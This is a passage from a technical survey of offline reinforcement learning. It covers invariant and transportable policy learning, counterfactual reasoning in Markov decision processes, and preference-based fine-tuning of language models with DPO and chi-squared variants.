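Saengkyongam and colleagues tried the method on records of 5,700 patients who took warfarin, an anti-clotting drug whose right dose varies greatly between patients. The records came from 21 research groups on four continents and include each patient's optimal dose, so the researchers could calculate the reward for any dose. They created a log by letting a policy based on body-mass index choose a low, medium or high dose and revealing only the reward for that choice. The data don't include the continents, so they sorted the 21 groups into four clusters by the racial composition of their patients. They trained policies on three clusters, using the ten features that best predicted the optimal dose, and tested them on the fourth.

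The invariant method did about as well as ordinary policy learning on all four clusters. A search for causes of the reward, based on the same tests, did not identify any single feature with confidence, but it indicated that at least one of race and the gene VKORC1 was a direct or indirect cause.

In a second experiment, the researchers removed the two genetic features and added an artificial one, computed from the genes by a formula that differed between clusters. The invariant method scored higher than the ordinary methods on most clusters, and nearly as high as a version set up in advance to avoid that feature. On one cluster it failed to reject the artificial feature, possibly because the other three clusters didn't differ enough. The evidence of a benefit thus comes only from data to which the researchers had added the kind of instability the method is designed for, and not from the real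 data.

### Sequences of decisions

A feature can affect later rewards without affecting the current one. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of CartPole, a standard task in which a cart must keep a pole balanced. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the reward, but predicting the return also requires their velocities.

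Some work studies *block Markov decision processes*, in which the policy sees observations of a hidden state, and each observation can come from only one state. The environments have the same states, transitions and rewards and differ only in what the policy observes, for instance because someone moved a robot's camera or changed the lighting. A new strain of an illness doesn't fit this model because it changes the transitions.

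Their main theorem concerns the features that directly determine the reward and everything that influences those features over time. Two observations with the same values for this whole set have the same expected reward for every action and the same probabilities for the set's next values. A policy therefore doesn't need any other information, such as the wallpaper in a kitchen where a robot washes dishes. The theorem assumes that each environment results from an intervention on a single observed variable. Finding the smallest such set from data also requires suitable kinds of interventions, as in invariant causal prediction.

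For learned representations, Zhang and colleagues prove that the error in a policy's value is at most

(J_R + γ · L · J_D)/(1 − γ)

where J_R is the largest error in the predicted reward, J_D is the largest error in the predicted transitions, and L measures how quickly the value changes with the representation. If J_R and L · J_D are both 0.01, the bound is 0.19 for γ = 0.9 and 1.99 for γ = 0.99. Both errors are maxima over all observations and actions, so a log with gaps can't guarantee that they are small.

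In a block Markov decision process, every observation reveals the state, so there are no hidden variables of the kind that made invariance necessary for single decisions. Invariance still helps a policy extrapolate when a new environment produces observations unlike any in the training data, as when a robot's camera is moved. This is compatible with the result of Saengkyongam and colleagues because they assume that the training data already contain every combination of features.

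The methods also differ in the data they need. Invariant policy learning works from a fixed log. So does the search for causal features in a block Markov decision process when the features are given and the relations are linear, because it only compares regressions on recorded transitions. Zhang and colleagues used an online algorithm, however, to train a policy together with a learned representation. *Invariant Policy Optimization*, by Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), also uses an online method, which looks for a representation on which a single rule for choosing actions is optimal in every training environment. It improves that rule by policy gradients, which require new trajectories from the current policy.

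### Spurious correlations from the agent's own habits

Unstable correlations can come from the policy as well as the environment. In *Bad Habits* (2023), Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek describe *policy confounding*, in which a policy creates them through the regularity of its own behavior.

In one example, an agent sees a colored signal at the start of a maze, and the color determines which of two goals at the far end is correct. The agent learns to take the upper path for one color and the lower path for the other. Its position then indicates the correct goal, so it can forget the signal and still succeed every time. If the floor is later icy and the agent slips from one path to the other, an agent that relies on position continues to the wrong goal. If it slips in 20% of runs, it succeeds in 80% of them, while an agent that remembers the signal can still succeed in all of them.

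Position in the maze predicts the correct goal only because the policy makes the agent's path depend on the signal. An online agent that still explores sees runs in which position and signal disagree, but these become rare as it settles into a habit. A log from one consistent expert may contain no such runs. More runs by the same expert won't help, but a few by someone with different habits would. So when a log comes from several doctors, the differences between their habits can be as useful as the differences between their hospitals.

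### Invariance between logged and optimized decisions

Qi, Su and colleagues use "invariance" in a different sense in *Data-Driven Offline Decision-Making via Invariant Representation Learning* (2022). They study offline design, such as choosing a molecule or a robot's shape using a fixed set of past designs with measured scores. An optimizer that searches for the highest predicted score tends to find designs unlike any in the data, whose scores the model overestimates. This is the same error as picking action B based on four trials.

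One method treats the logged designs as one environment and the optimizer's proposals as another. The model computes a representation of each design and predicts the score from it, and training pushes the representations of the two groups to have the same distribution. If the optimizer proposes designs far from the data, the two distributions can match only if the representation discards the information that distinguishes good designs from bad ones. Those proposals then get mediocre predictions, so the optimizer is less likely to move far from the data.

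In the original two-action example, a policy that always picks B matches the log only if the representation doesn't distinguish A from B. Both actions are then predicted to succeed at the log's average rate, 60.06%, and B loses its apparent advantage. Pessimism instead ranks B well below A. Pulling uncertain predictions toward the average is less cautious, and it protects less if the unfamiliar decision is much worse than average.

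Qi and colleagues require the features to have the same distribution in both groups, which can hold even if the features predict the outcome differently in each. This type of invariance has no causal interpretation. Invariant causal prediction and invariant policies instead require the outcome to have the same distribution given the chosen features.

### Combining hospitals that are each wrong

The methods so far keep whatever is stable across all environments and discard the rest. An analyst who knows which parts of each environment differ from the target, where the policy will act, can use more of the data. Methods for doing this belong to *transportability*, a branch of causal inference. The analyst draws a *selection diagram*, a causal graph with an extra node pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ between a data source and the target. Rules for reading the graph then determine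 which quantities carry over.

Suppose doctors decide whether to prescribe a drug before they learn whether the patient has an infection, which the drug does not affect. A new hospital has the same recovery rate as hospital 1 for each combination of drug and infection, but infections are as common there as at hospital 2.

| | Patients infected | Infected patients who recover, drug / no drug | Other patients who recover, drug / no drug | All patients, drug / no drug |
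|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 50% | 50% / 30% | 70% / 80% | 60% / 55% |
| Hospital 2 | 20% | 60% / 20% | 80% / 70% | 76% / 60% |
| New hospital | 20% | 50% / 30% | 70% / 80% | 66% / 70% |

The drug is better on average at both source hospitals, so a policy learned from either log, or from the two pooled, would prescribe it. But combining hospital 1's recovery rates with hospital 2's infection rate shows that the new hospital should not prescribe it.

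*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) extends this reasoning to logs with hidden confounders. For a confounded log from hospital 1, the method requires two instruments, one that shifts the doctors' choices and one that shifts the side variable, here infection. It uses them to find a bridge function h(w, a, x), the mean outcome for patients with recorded features x if infection were set to w and treatment to a. Averaging h over the infection rate at hospital 2 gives the effect of each treatment there. In a second version, the side variable is a mediator, so the treatment changes its distribution. Hospital 2's data then also have to be corrected for confounding, which the method does with proxies.

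To handle sampling error, the method scores each policy by its lowest value over a set of plausible bridge functions, as in the earlier work with proxies. For single decisions, if the functions are linear with fixed dimension and coverage is adequate, the chosen policy's shortfall shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the size of the smallest dataset.

### What the sequential guarantee assumes

For sequences, Liao and colleagues assume that each next state equals a function of the current state, action and side variable, plus noise. They also assume that the transitions of the new environment are Gaussian with known variance, and that the functions to be learned are linear in known features. Their bound on the shortfall has the form

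H² · [√(C₁ · C_w/(L² · K₁)) + √(C₂/K₂)]

apart from constants, logarithms and factors for the dimensions. H is the number of steps, and K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of trajectories from the two sources. C₁ and C₂ measure how well each source covers the states and actions that the best policy would visit in the new environment. L, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the instrument, and C_w measures how much the side variable's distribution differs between the first source and the new environment.

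In the infection example, C_w is 0.2²/0.5 + 0.8²/0.5 = 1.36, so the difference in infection rates increases the data needed from hospital 1 by about a third. Halving the strength of the instrument requires four times as many trajectories from the first source. Doubling the number of steps requires 16 times as many from both sources, if nothing else changes.

The guarantee seems safest for hidden variables that are drawn afresh at every step. The algorithm plans with a Markov decision process in the recorded state, but the stated Markov condition covers the recorded and hidden states together. That condition would also allow a hidden variable that persists, in which case the recorded state alone may not be enough to predict the next recorded state, as with the frail patients earlier.

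The pessimistic sets shrink as the logs grow, so they don't protect against an error in the selection diagram, such as a mechanism that the analyst wrongly believed to be the same in two places. Double pessimism requires a set of possible changes, but the analyst doesn't need to know which mechanism changes. Invariant policy learning requires neither a diagram nor a radius, but it can't use a source that shares only part of its mechanism with the target, as both hospitals do here.

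### What the simulations test

Liao and colleagues compared the full method with versions that each left out part of it. The first simulation involved single decisions, with up to 16,000 observations per source, and the figures are root-mean-square errors in the estimated treatment effects. The second had four states, four actions and five steps, with up to 32,000 trajectories per source, and the figures are shortfalls in return.

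| Method | Error in treatment effects | Shortfall over five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, smallest dataset | 1.7 | 0.119 |
| Full method, largest dataset | 0.085 | 0.005 |
| No instruments, levels off near | 0.30 | 0.055 |
| First source only, levels off near | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| Second source only, levels off near | 0.37 | – |
| Pooled data without adjustment, levels off near | 0.31 | 0.44 |

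Only the full method kept improving over the whole range, as the identification theorems predict. With longer episodes, its shortfall stayed flat while those of the simpler methods grew. With 1,000 trajectories, however, its shortfall was still larger than the levels where two of the simpler methods eventually leveled off.

The simulations satisfied the assumptions about which mechanisms the sources shared, so they don't show what happens when the diagram is wrong. One test did add a reward term that the model couldn't represent, and the shortfall grew gradually with the size of the misfit. The sequential experiment didn't use the algorithm covered by the theorem. It used discrete states and planned with its best estimates, without the pessimistic sets or the Gaussian model.

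### How offline methods do in new environments

Broader tests suggest that current offline methods generalize poorly even when hidden variables aren't the main difficulty. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Mediratta, You and colleagues trained policies on logs from a limited number of simple video game levels and of shopping instructions on a simulated website, then tested them on new levels and instructions. Offline methods did worse than online reinforcement learning in both the training environments and the new ones. Plain imitation of the logged actions generalized better than both leading offline reinforcement learning algorithms and methods that model trajectories as sequences. Training on data from more varied environments improved all offline methods' results in new environments, but adding more data from the same environments did not.

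Some of this weakness may be unrelated to new environments. Park, Frans and colleagues, in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024), found that offline policies often fail even in the environment where the data was logged, because they generalize badly to states that they reach when deployed but that are missing from the data.

The video-game results support the emphasis on varied environments but provide little evidence about invariance itself, because Mediratta and colleagues compared only standard algorithms, none of which searches for invariant features. New levels of a game also keep its rules and change mainly its layout and appearance, as in a block Markov decision process. A benchmark for invariant policies would need features whose relation to a hidden cause changes between environments, as the artificial warfarin feature does.

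### How many environments are enough?

There are two ways to justify generalizing from training environments to new ones, and they require very different numbers of training environments. One assumes that all environments are independent draws from one distribution, in which case the error shrinks as the number of draws grows. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves such a bound for pessimistic learning. One term depends on how well the logs cover each environment, and another is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of environments, regardless of how much data each contributes. Going from four hospitals to 400 divides the second term by ten. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which standard agents needed many thousands of training environments before they could handle new ones.

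Methods based on invariance should need far fewer environments, because they rely on how environments differ rather than how many there are. If a blood marker matches the gene in 90% of patients at one hospital and 80% at another, those two hospitals are enough to show that the marker is unstable, whereas a thousand hospitals with the same match rate would not be. For linear predictors, we know precise conditions under which the environments suffice, such as having more environments than unstable features, but no comparable condition is known for policies over many steps with learned representations. An analyst also cannot check from the log that the training environments vary in the ways that future ones will.

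It is also unclear how to divide a fixed budget between more hospitals and more patients per hospital. The video-game tests and the simulations of the invariance test both favor more environments. But if each hospital contributes only a few hundred patients, a difference like the one between 76% and 72% is hard to detect between any two hospitals, and a method would have to combine weak evidence from many. Saengkyongam and colleagues treat invariance as a yes-or-no property and suggest that future work could trade some of it for better predictions, as anchor regression does. A policy could then give a slightly unstable feature less weight instead of ignoring it.

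## Which questions need counterfactuals in the strict sense?

The methods described so far concern a policy's expected return on future cases. People also ask about past cases, such as whether a patient who died would have lived with a different treatment. These questions are counterfactual in the strict sense, and even a perfect randomized trial may not answer them.

### Three levels of question

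Seeing, doing and imagining are the three levels of what Bareinboim and colleagues call the Pearl causal hierarchy.

| Level | Activity | Example from the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | How often do treated patients recover? |
| Intervention | Doing | How many patients would recover if the clinic treated everyone? |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | This patient went untreated and stayed ill. Would the drug have helped? |

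The answer to the third question is P(Y(1) = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0). This probability combines what happened under one action with what would have happened under another.

Evaluating a policy for future patients requires only the second level, because the formula for J(π) does not involve how one patient would have responded to two different treatments. Levine and colleagues were therefore using "counterfactual" loosely when they applied the term to offline reinforcement learning.

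### What perfect experiments leave open

Let U be a hidden fair coin with values 0 and 1, and consider two models of how an action A affects an outcome Y:

Model 1: Y = U
Model 2: Y = A xor U, which equals U if A = 0 and 1 − U if A = 1

If we set A to 0, Y equals the coin flip in both models. If we set A to 1, Y equals the coin flip in the first model and its opposite in the second. For each value of A, Y is therefore 1 with probability 1/2 in both models, so no experiment that sets or randomizes A can distinguish them, however large it is.

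Now take a case with A = 0 and Y = 0. Both models imply that U = 0. If A had been 1, Y would have been 0 according to the first model and 1 according to the second. The models give these different answers even though they predict the same distribution of outcomes under every intervention.

The clinic has the same problem. In the weighting example, 50% of severe patients recover with the drug and 30% without it. Here are three models that match both rates:

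| Model | Treated and recovered: would have recovered without the drug | Treated and stayed ill: would have recovered without the drug | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug never harms anyone | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| The two outcomes are unrelated | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| No patient recovers both ways | 0% | 60% | 30% |

The average is the same in every row, so the value of withholding the drug doesn't depend on the model. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, prove this for sequences of decisions. If we compute a policy's counterfactual return for each logged episode and average over the episodes the behavior policy produces, we get the first policy's ordinary expected return, because the distribution of the background noise doesn't depend on the policy. We can infer something from each episode about its own noise, but averaging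 over all episodes restores the original distribution.

Treating 100 severe patients adds 20 recoveries in every model, but the models differ in who benefits. In the first model, the drug helps 20 patients and harms nobody, while in the last it helps 50 and harms 30. Someone who considers it worse to harm a patient than to fail to help one would need to know which model is right, so their objective does require the third level.

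### Choosing one answer with Gumbel-max models

Computing a counterfactual from a complete structural causal model takes three steps. *Abduction* infers the noise from what happened, *action* changes the decision, and *prediction* runs the model again with the inferred noise. But many models fit the same transition probabilities, so those probabilities alone don't determine which model to use.

Oberst and Sontag illustrate this with four possible outcomes, which we can think of as a patient's condition after treatment. The patient's condition did not change after drug A, and we want to know what it would have been after drug B.

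| Outcome | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 25% | 0% |
| Unchanged | 25% | 25% |
| Better | 30% | 25% |
| Cured | 20% | 50% |

In one model, each patient has a random number between 0 and 1, and each drug has a scale divided among the outcomes in the order of the table. The patient's outcome is the one at that number on the drug's scale. A patient who is unchanged on drug A must have a number between 0.25 and 0.5, which corresponds to "better" on drug B's scale. If the last two outcomes swap places on both scales, the same number corresponds to "cured". Both versions reproduce the table exactly.

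The first answer seems odd, because drug B makes "better" less likely and leaves the chance of "unchanged" the same. Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers by assuming *counterfactual stability*, which lets the outcome change from i to j only if the new action multiplies the probability of j by more than it multiplies the probability of i. Here the factors are 1 for "unchanged", 0.83 for "better" and 2.5 for "cured", so the patient could have been cured but not better. With two outcomes, stability implies *monotonicity*, which means that an action that raises the overall success rate never turns a success into a failure. In the clinic, monotonicity selects the first row of the table of models.

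With more than two outcomes, stability doesn't always give a single answer, so Oberst and Sontag choose a specific model. A *Gumbel-max* model produces the outcome j with the largest value of

log pⱼ + gⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability of outcome j under the chosen action, and the gⱼ are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution. This reproduces any set of probabilities exactly and satisfies stability. For abduction, we can draw many sets of noise values and keep those that give the observed outcome. We then replace the probabilities with those for the other action and see which outcome now has the largest value. In the example, the patient would have been unchanged with probability 77% and cured with probability 23%.

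No data can confirm this model over its alternatives. In the coin example it gives Y = U, because under it an action that leaves all probabilities the same never changes the outcome. In medicine, stability would fail for a drug that helps most patients but causes a fatal allergic reaction in a few.

### The sepsis simulation

Oberst and Sontag wanted to help doctors check a learned policy against individual records. They simulated sepsis patients with four vital signs and three treatments. Patients went home once all their vital signs were normal and treatment had stopped, and they died if at least three vital signs were abnormal at once. The behavior policy was nearly optimal and had access to all the information about the patient, including diabetes status. The researchers then removed glucose and diabetes from a log of 1,000 patients, fitted a Markov decision process to it and computed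 the best policy for that model.

Weighted importance sampling and simulation from the fitted model both rated the new policy above the behavior policy, although it was actually much worse. Averaging Gumbel-max counterfactuals gave a similarly optimistic estimate, as expected from the averaging result, because the method used the same faulty transition probabilities.

The individual cases were more useful. For each patient, the researchers generated five counterfactual trajectories and recorded the most common outcome. Ten percent of the patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. One such patient's full record showed that the policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. The model had no glucose data, so it predicted a quick discharge.

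Deciding which deaths the policy would have prevented is a third-level question. Finding the flaw may not require answering it, since a doctor could also review the records where the new policy disagrees most with the old one. The experiment doesn't compare the two ways of selecting records, so the benefit of the counterfactual step is plausible but unmeasured.

### Bounds instead of a single model

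In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) compute the range of answers over all compatible models. They build on a general method in which each noise value represents a rule that assigns a next state to every state-action pair. With 16 states and four actions there are 16⁶⁴ such rules, or about 10⁷⁷, far too many to search. They prove that for a Markov decision process without hidden confounders, the bounds reduce to short formulas.

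Without further assumptions, the bounds can be as wide as 0 to 1. The researchers therefore assume counterfactual stability and a second condition that they call counterfactual monotonicity. Under this condition, observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual case, and failing to observe a possible outcome can't make it more likely. Gumbel-max models sometimes violate the second half. For the patient who was unchanged on drug A, the formulas give these probabilities under drug B:

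| Outcome with drug B | No assumptions | Both assumptions | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unchanged | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.77 |
| Better | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cured | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.23 |

In the five test environments, the assumptions narrowed the average range only modestly, from 0.65 to 0.55 in the most uncertain one. But these averages exclude transitions with an upper bound of zero, including those that stability rules out.

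The ranges at each time step form the uncertainty set of a robust Markov decision process, so solving the robust Bellman equation gives the policy with the highest worst-case value. Unlike a set that accounts for sampling error, this one doesn't shrink with more data. The robust policies had much higher worst-case values than Gumbel-max policies, for example 1,660 against −85 in a sepsis simulation. But they are built to maximize worst-case value, so the comparison measures how much worse a policy could do if its causal model is wrong, rather than the policies' average performance.

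A policy that would have been best for one past case may be wrong for the next. Suppose one drug cures 60% of patients and another cures 50%. The first is the better choice for a new patient, but if it has already failed a particular patient, giving that patient the second instead could not have led to a worse result. When the logged actions turned out well, the bias is toward them. Repeating an action in the same state gives the observed result with certainty, whereas any other action has a range of possible results. The robust policy can therefore follow the log closely, much as a pessimistic policy does.

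In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) extend the bounds to transition probabilities estimated from data. They put a confidence interval around each probability and take the worst case over both the intervals and the causal models. If the intervals contain the true transition model with 90% probability, the counterfactual bounds hold with at least 90% probability.

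The method can then find the fewest changes to a sequence of actions that would have guaranteed a given expected return. In one grid task where an agent walked into a fire, changing one action would have kept it out on most counterfactual paths, and changing two would have taken it to the goal on more than 60% of them. Gumbel-max models often underestimated how many changes were needed. Questions about responsibility and explanation have this form, and they can't be rephrased as questions about future cases.

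Using counterfactuals to evaluate a policy loses information. In another grid test, the new policy's true expected return was 333. The lower and upper counterfactual bounds averaged 249 and 387 with the exact transition probabilities, and 183 and 398 with a model learned from 10,000 trajectories. Both ranges contain the true value, but the Bellman equation gives 333 directly when the exact probabilities are known.

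### Making new training data

Some offline methods use counterfactuals to add invented transitions to a log. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (2020) applies to scenes whose parts move independently for a while, such as two balls that aren't touching. It creates a new transition by combining one ball's movement from one logged transition with the other ball's movement from another. If each ball appears in 100 positions in the log, recombination can cover 10,000 pairs of positions. *MoCoDA* (2022) instead learns a dynamics model with the same local independence and applies it to new combinations of states and actions. Standard offline algorithms failed on a robotic manipulation task outside the range of the original log, but an offline agent solved it with the extra data.

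These methods improve coverage but assume that the parts don't affect each other at that moment. If two balls would have collided, for example, the recombined transition is wrong. The methods don't need the third level, because a learning algorithm only requires a recombined transition to have the same distribution as a real one from the new starting point. It does when the parts and their noise are independent.

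*Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2023) uses all three steps of a counterfactual calculation. The data consist of a few expert demonstrations and many unlabeled ones of mixed quality. A neural network infers the noise behind an expert transition, the algorithm substitutes a state and action from the unlabeled data, and the model generates a new next state. A policy trained on the original demonstrations then supplies the action an expert might take there, so any mistakes this policy makes in unfamiliar states enter the new data.

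To make the noise identifiable, the method assumes that part of it is additive and that the log contains an extra variable, such as a time index, that is related to the rest. Assumptions about how noise enters can fully determine a counterfactual. Suppose a robot moved 1.2 meters when its model predicted 1.0, and the model predicts 0.5 for another action. If the noise adds to the prediction, the robot would have moved 0.7 meters under the other action. If the noise is symmetric, a model in which the other action reverses the noise's sign fits every experiment equally well and gives 0.3 meters.

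Sun and colleagues report significantly better results than existing methods on standard control tasks and in new environments. But if the noise is independent of the state and action, a model that drew fresh noise each time would produce the same distribution of next states. In that case, the benefit comes from more varied states and doesn't depend on which noise value belonged to which expert transition.

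### Counterfactual rollouts

*Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) studies agents that learn to reach a goal from a demonstrator that sees more than they do. In one task, a short route runs beside lava, and the demonstrator pauses whenever the wind would blow it into the lava. Moving forward on this route is therefore always safe in the log, and the agent, which can't see the wind, learns to move forward regardless of it.

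Their method splits the effect of setting the action to a according to the action a′ that the demonstrator chose:

P(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σₐ′ P(a′ | s) · P(S′(a) = s′ | s, a′)

where S′(a) is the next state if someone sets the action to a. The log determines the term with a′ = a, while the others are counterfactual. In the clinic without recorded severity, 58% of treated patients recovered, and treating everyone gives 70%. Half of the patients were treated, so 82% of the untreated ones would have recovered with the drug. With two actions, a randomized trial reveals the missing number by subtraction. The coin example was harder because it also conditioned on the outcome.

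Without a trial, assuming the worst case for the missing terms gives the same kind of bound as the causal Bellman equation. Huang and colleagues narrow this bound by assuming that the next-state distribution changes gradually with both the action being evaluated and the one the demonstrator chose. They train a model that matches the demonstrations when the two actions agree and shifts its predictions toward states reached by unskilled behavior when the actions differ. The agent then learns from trajectories generated by this model, while the comparison method learns from the recorded trajectories.

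| Task | Success with counterfactual rollouts | Success with recorded trajectories | Extra data for the rollout model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor beside lava | 92% | 51% | 1,000 trajectories of random behavior |
| Maze with a swamp | 100% | 35% | None |
| Four-legged robot avoiding falling rocks | 82% | 63% | Up to 300 forced crossings that ended in a collision |

The swamp task is the cleanest comparison, because every method had the same 6,600 episodes, including 1,451 that ended in the swamp. The comparison method always took the shortcut, and its success rate was close to 34%, the chance that all three swamp cells on the way are harmless. The new method always took the detour. It had some additional information, though, because its model of the demonstrator used only the episodes that the demonstrator had produced.

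In the other two tasks, part of the gain may come from the extra data. An agent that acts at random ignores the wind, so an ordinary model fitted to its trajectories could learn that stepping forward beside the lava is fatal about one time in ten. None of the four comparison methods received these data or allowed for hidden confounders. The experiments show that ignoring confounding can hurt performance, but not that counterfactual rollouts work better than other ways of dealing with it.

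The goal of the rollouts can be defined without the third level. The algorithm samples the demonstrator's action again at every step, which averages the counterfactual terms into an ordinary transition probability. The counterfactual terms make it possible to state the smoothness assumption, which concerns how outcomes vary with the action the demonstrator would have chosen.

### Using the intended action

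In the robot task's forced crossings, the demonstrator had decided to wait and the researchers made it cross. Such data show what happens when someone overrides an intention, which can help with decisions. Bareinboim and colleagues describe policies that take the agent's intended action as an input, and a way to learn these policies by randomizing actions.

Suppose the clinic's drug raises the recovery rate from 30% to 50% for severe patients but lowers it from 80% to 70% for mild ones. Severity isn't recorded, and the doctors wrongly believe that the drug helps mild patients and harms severe ones, so they intend to treat 80% of mild patients and 20% of severe ones.

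| Doctor's intention | Recover with the drug | Recover without it |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 66% | 70% |
| No drug | 54% | 40% |

If half of all patients are severe, following the doctors' intentions gives a recovery rate of 53%, treating nobody gives 55%, treating everyone gives 60%, and doing the opposite of what the doctors intend gives 62%. The log contains the 66% and the 40%, and we can calculate the other two figures by subtraction using the results of a randomized trial. If the clinic records each intention before anyone acts on it, the intention becomes part of the state, and evaluating the policy of doing the opposite is again a second-level question.

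## Do these ideas carry over to training language models on preference data?

Developers often fine-tune a language model on a fixed set of comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. In offline reinforcement learning terms, the prompt x is the state, the whole response y is the action, and the model that wrote the responses, called the *reference policy* π_ref, is the behavior policy. Only one decision follows each prompt, so there is no Bellman equation to solve and no need for Bellman completeness. Coverage remains a problem because the log contains only a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

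### From comparisons to a policy

Most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which each response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A difference of 1 in reward means that 73% of comparisons favor the better response. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the developer fits a reward model to the comparisons and then looks for the policy that maximizes

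E[r(x, y)] − β · E[log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))]

The second average is the relative entropy between the new policy and the reference, and β sets the strength of this penalty.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. The policy that maximizes this objective is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Both responses to a prompt share the same Z(x), so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. For a comparison in which y₊ beat y₋, the Bradley–Terry model then gives the loss for *direct preference optimization* (DPO):

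−log σ(M), where M = β log(π(y₊ | x)/π_ref(y₊ | x)) − β log(π(y₋ | x)/π_ref(y₋ | x))

The loss contains only logged responses, and it depends only on how their probabilities change relative to each other. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two responses a probability of 1%. A policy that gives 0.5% to the preferred response and 0.05% to the other has a lower loss than the reference, but it also moves the remaining 1.45% of the probability to responses that nobody compared. Which of those responses become more likely depends on how the neural network generalizes.

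### A stronger penalty for unfamiliar responses

Models trained with RLHF or DPO often get worse if training continues too long or the penalty is weak, a problem known as *overoptimization*. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the relative-entropy penalty is too weak to prevent it. Their alternative to DPO is *chi-squared preference optimization*, or χPO. One of their examples has a single prompt, four possible responses and n comparisons. In about 13% of logs with n = 100, neither of the two rare responses appears, so even if one of them is known to be good, the data don't show which. The table shows what happens if the learner picks the wrong one, with β = 0.1 for both methods.

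| Response | True reward | Estimated reward | Reference policy | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 93% |
| Rare and good | 1 | 0 | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Rare and bad | 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 60% | 3% |
| Common and bad | 0 | 0 | 49% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Expected true reward | | | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

DPO produces a worse policy than the reference policy. It also makes both logged responses less likely, including the one people preferred. Researchers have observed the same pattern in real training runs.

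If rewards lie between 0 and R, a policy trained with the relative-entropy penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about e^(R/β), which is 22,000 for R = 1 and β = 0.1. A chi-square penalty limits the factor to the order of 1 + R/β, which is 11 for the same values. χPO adds this penalty to DPO by replacing log w in the margin M with w + log w, where w = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x).

The chi-square penalty works well because, apart from constants, it equals the average of w over the new policy's responses. This average is a coverage coefficient C_π, and it limits how much larger the reward model's errors can be on the new policy's responses than on the logged ones. If β is well chosen, the shortfall of χPO relative to any policy π′ is at most of the order of

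V · e^(2R) · √(C_π′ · log(|Π|/δ)/n)

where V limits the reward differences that the candidate policies in Π can imply, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The log therefore has to cover only one good policy, as with the pessimistic methods discussed earlier. The factor e^(2R) comes from the Bradley–Terry model. When one response is far better than another, nearly everyone prefers it, so the comparisons contain little information about the size of the difference. The best β depends on C_π′, which is unknown, and a β chosen without it gives a bound proportional to C_π′ instead of its square root.

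A larger β also helps DPO. With β = 0.2, its expected reward in the example rises to 0.42. But Huang and colleagues construct a more elaborate problem in which no β gives DPO a comparable guarantee.

They tested both methods on summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, using Pythia-1b, a model with one billion parameters. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged how often each method's summaries beat a baseline. An epoch is one pass through the data.

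| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row uses the usual settings for DPO, and the difference there is within the margin of error. χPO tolerates poor settings much better than DPO does, although it also got worse after four epochs with β = 0.05. Huang and colleagues call these experiments preliminary.

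### Whose preferences should count in the worst case?

χPO protects against gaps in the log but assumes that users have the same preferences as the people who labeled the comparisons. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, drop this assumption. They minimize the highest average DPO loss over all data distributions within a fixed distance of the log. For relative-entropy sets, their method KLDPO approximates the worst case by giving each comparison a weight proportional to exp(loss/τ), where a smaller τ means more caution. For Wasserstein sets, their method WDPO adds a penalty on how quickly the loss changes when the data change slightly.

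Suppose 80 of 100 comparisons each have a loss of 0.3, while the other 20 reflect a minority taste and each have a loss of 1.3. With τ = 1, KLDPO raises the minority's share of the total weight from 20% to 40%.

Another robust version of DPO does the opposite, giving less weight to comparisons with higher loss. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) propose this method, Dr. DPO, in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* to protect against wrong labels. Its weights are proportional to exp(−loss/β′), so with β′ = 1 the same 20 comparisons would have only 8% of the weight. Their formula maximizes the likelihood over nearby distributions, which is a best case, although they describe it as optimizing against a worst case.

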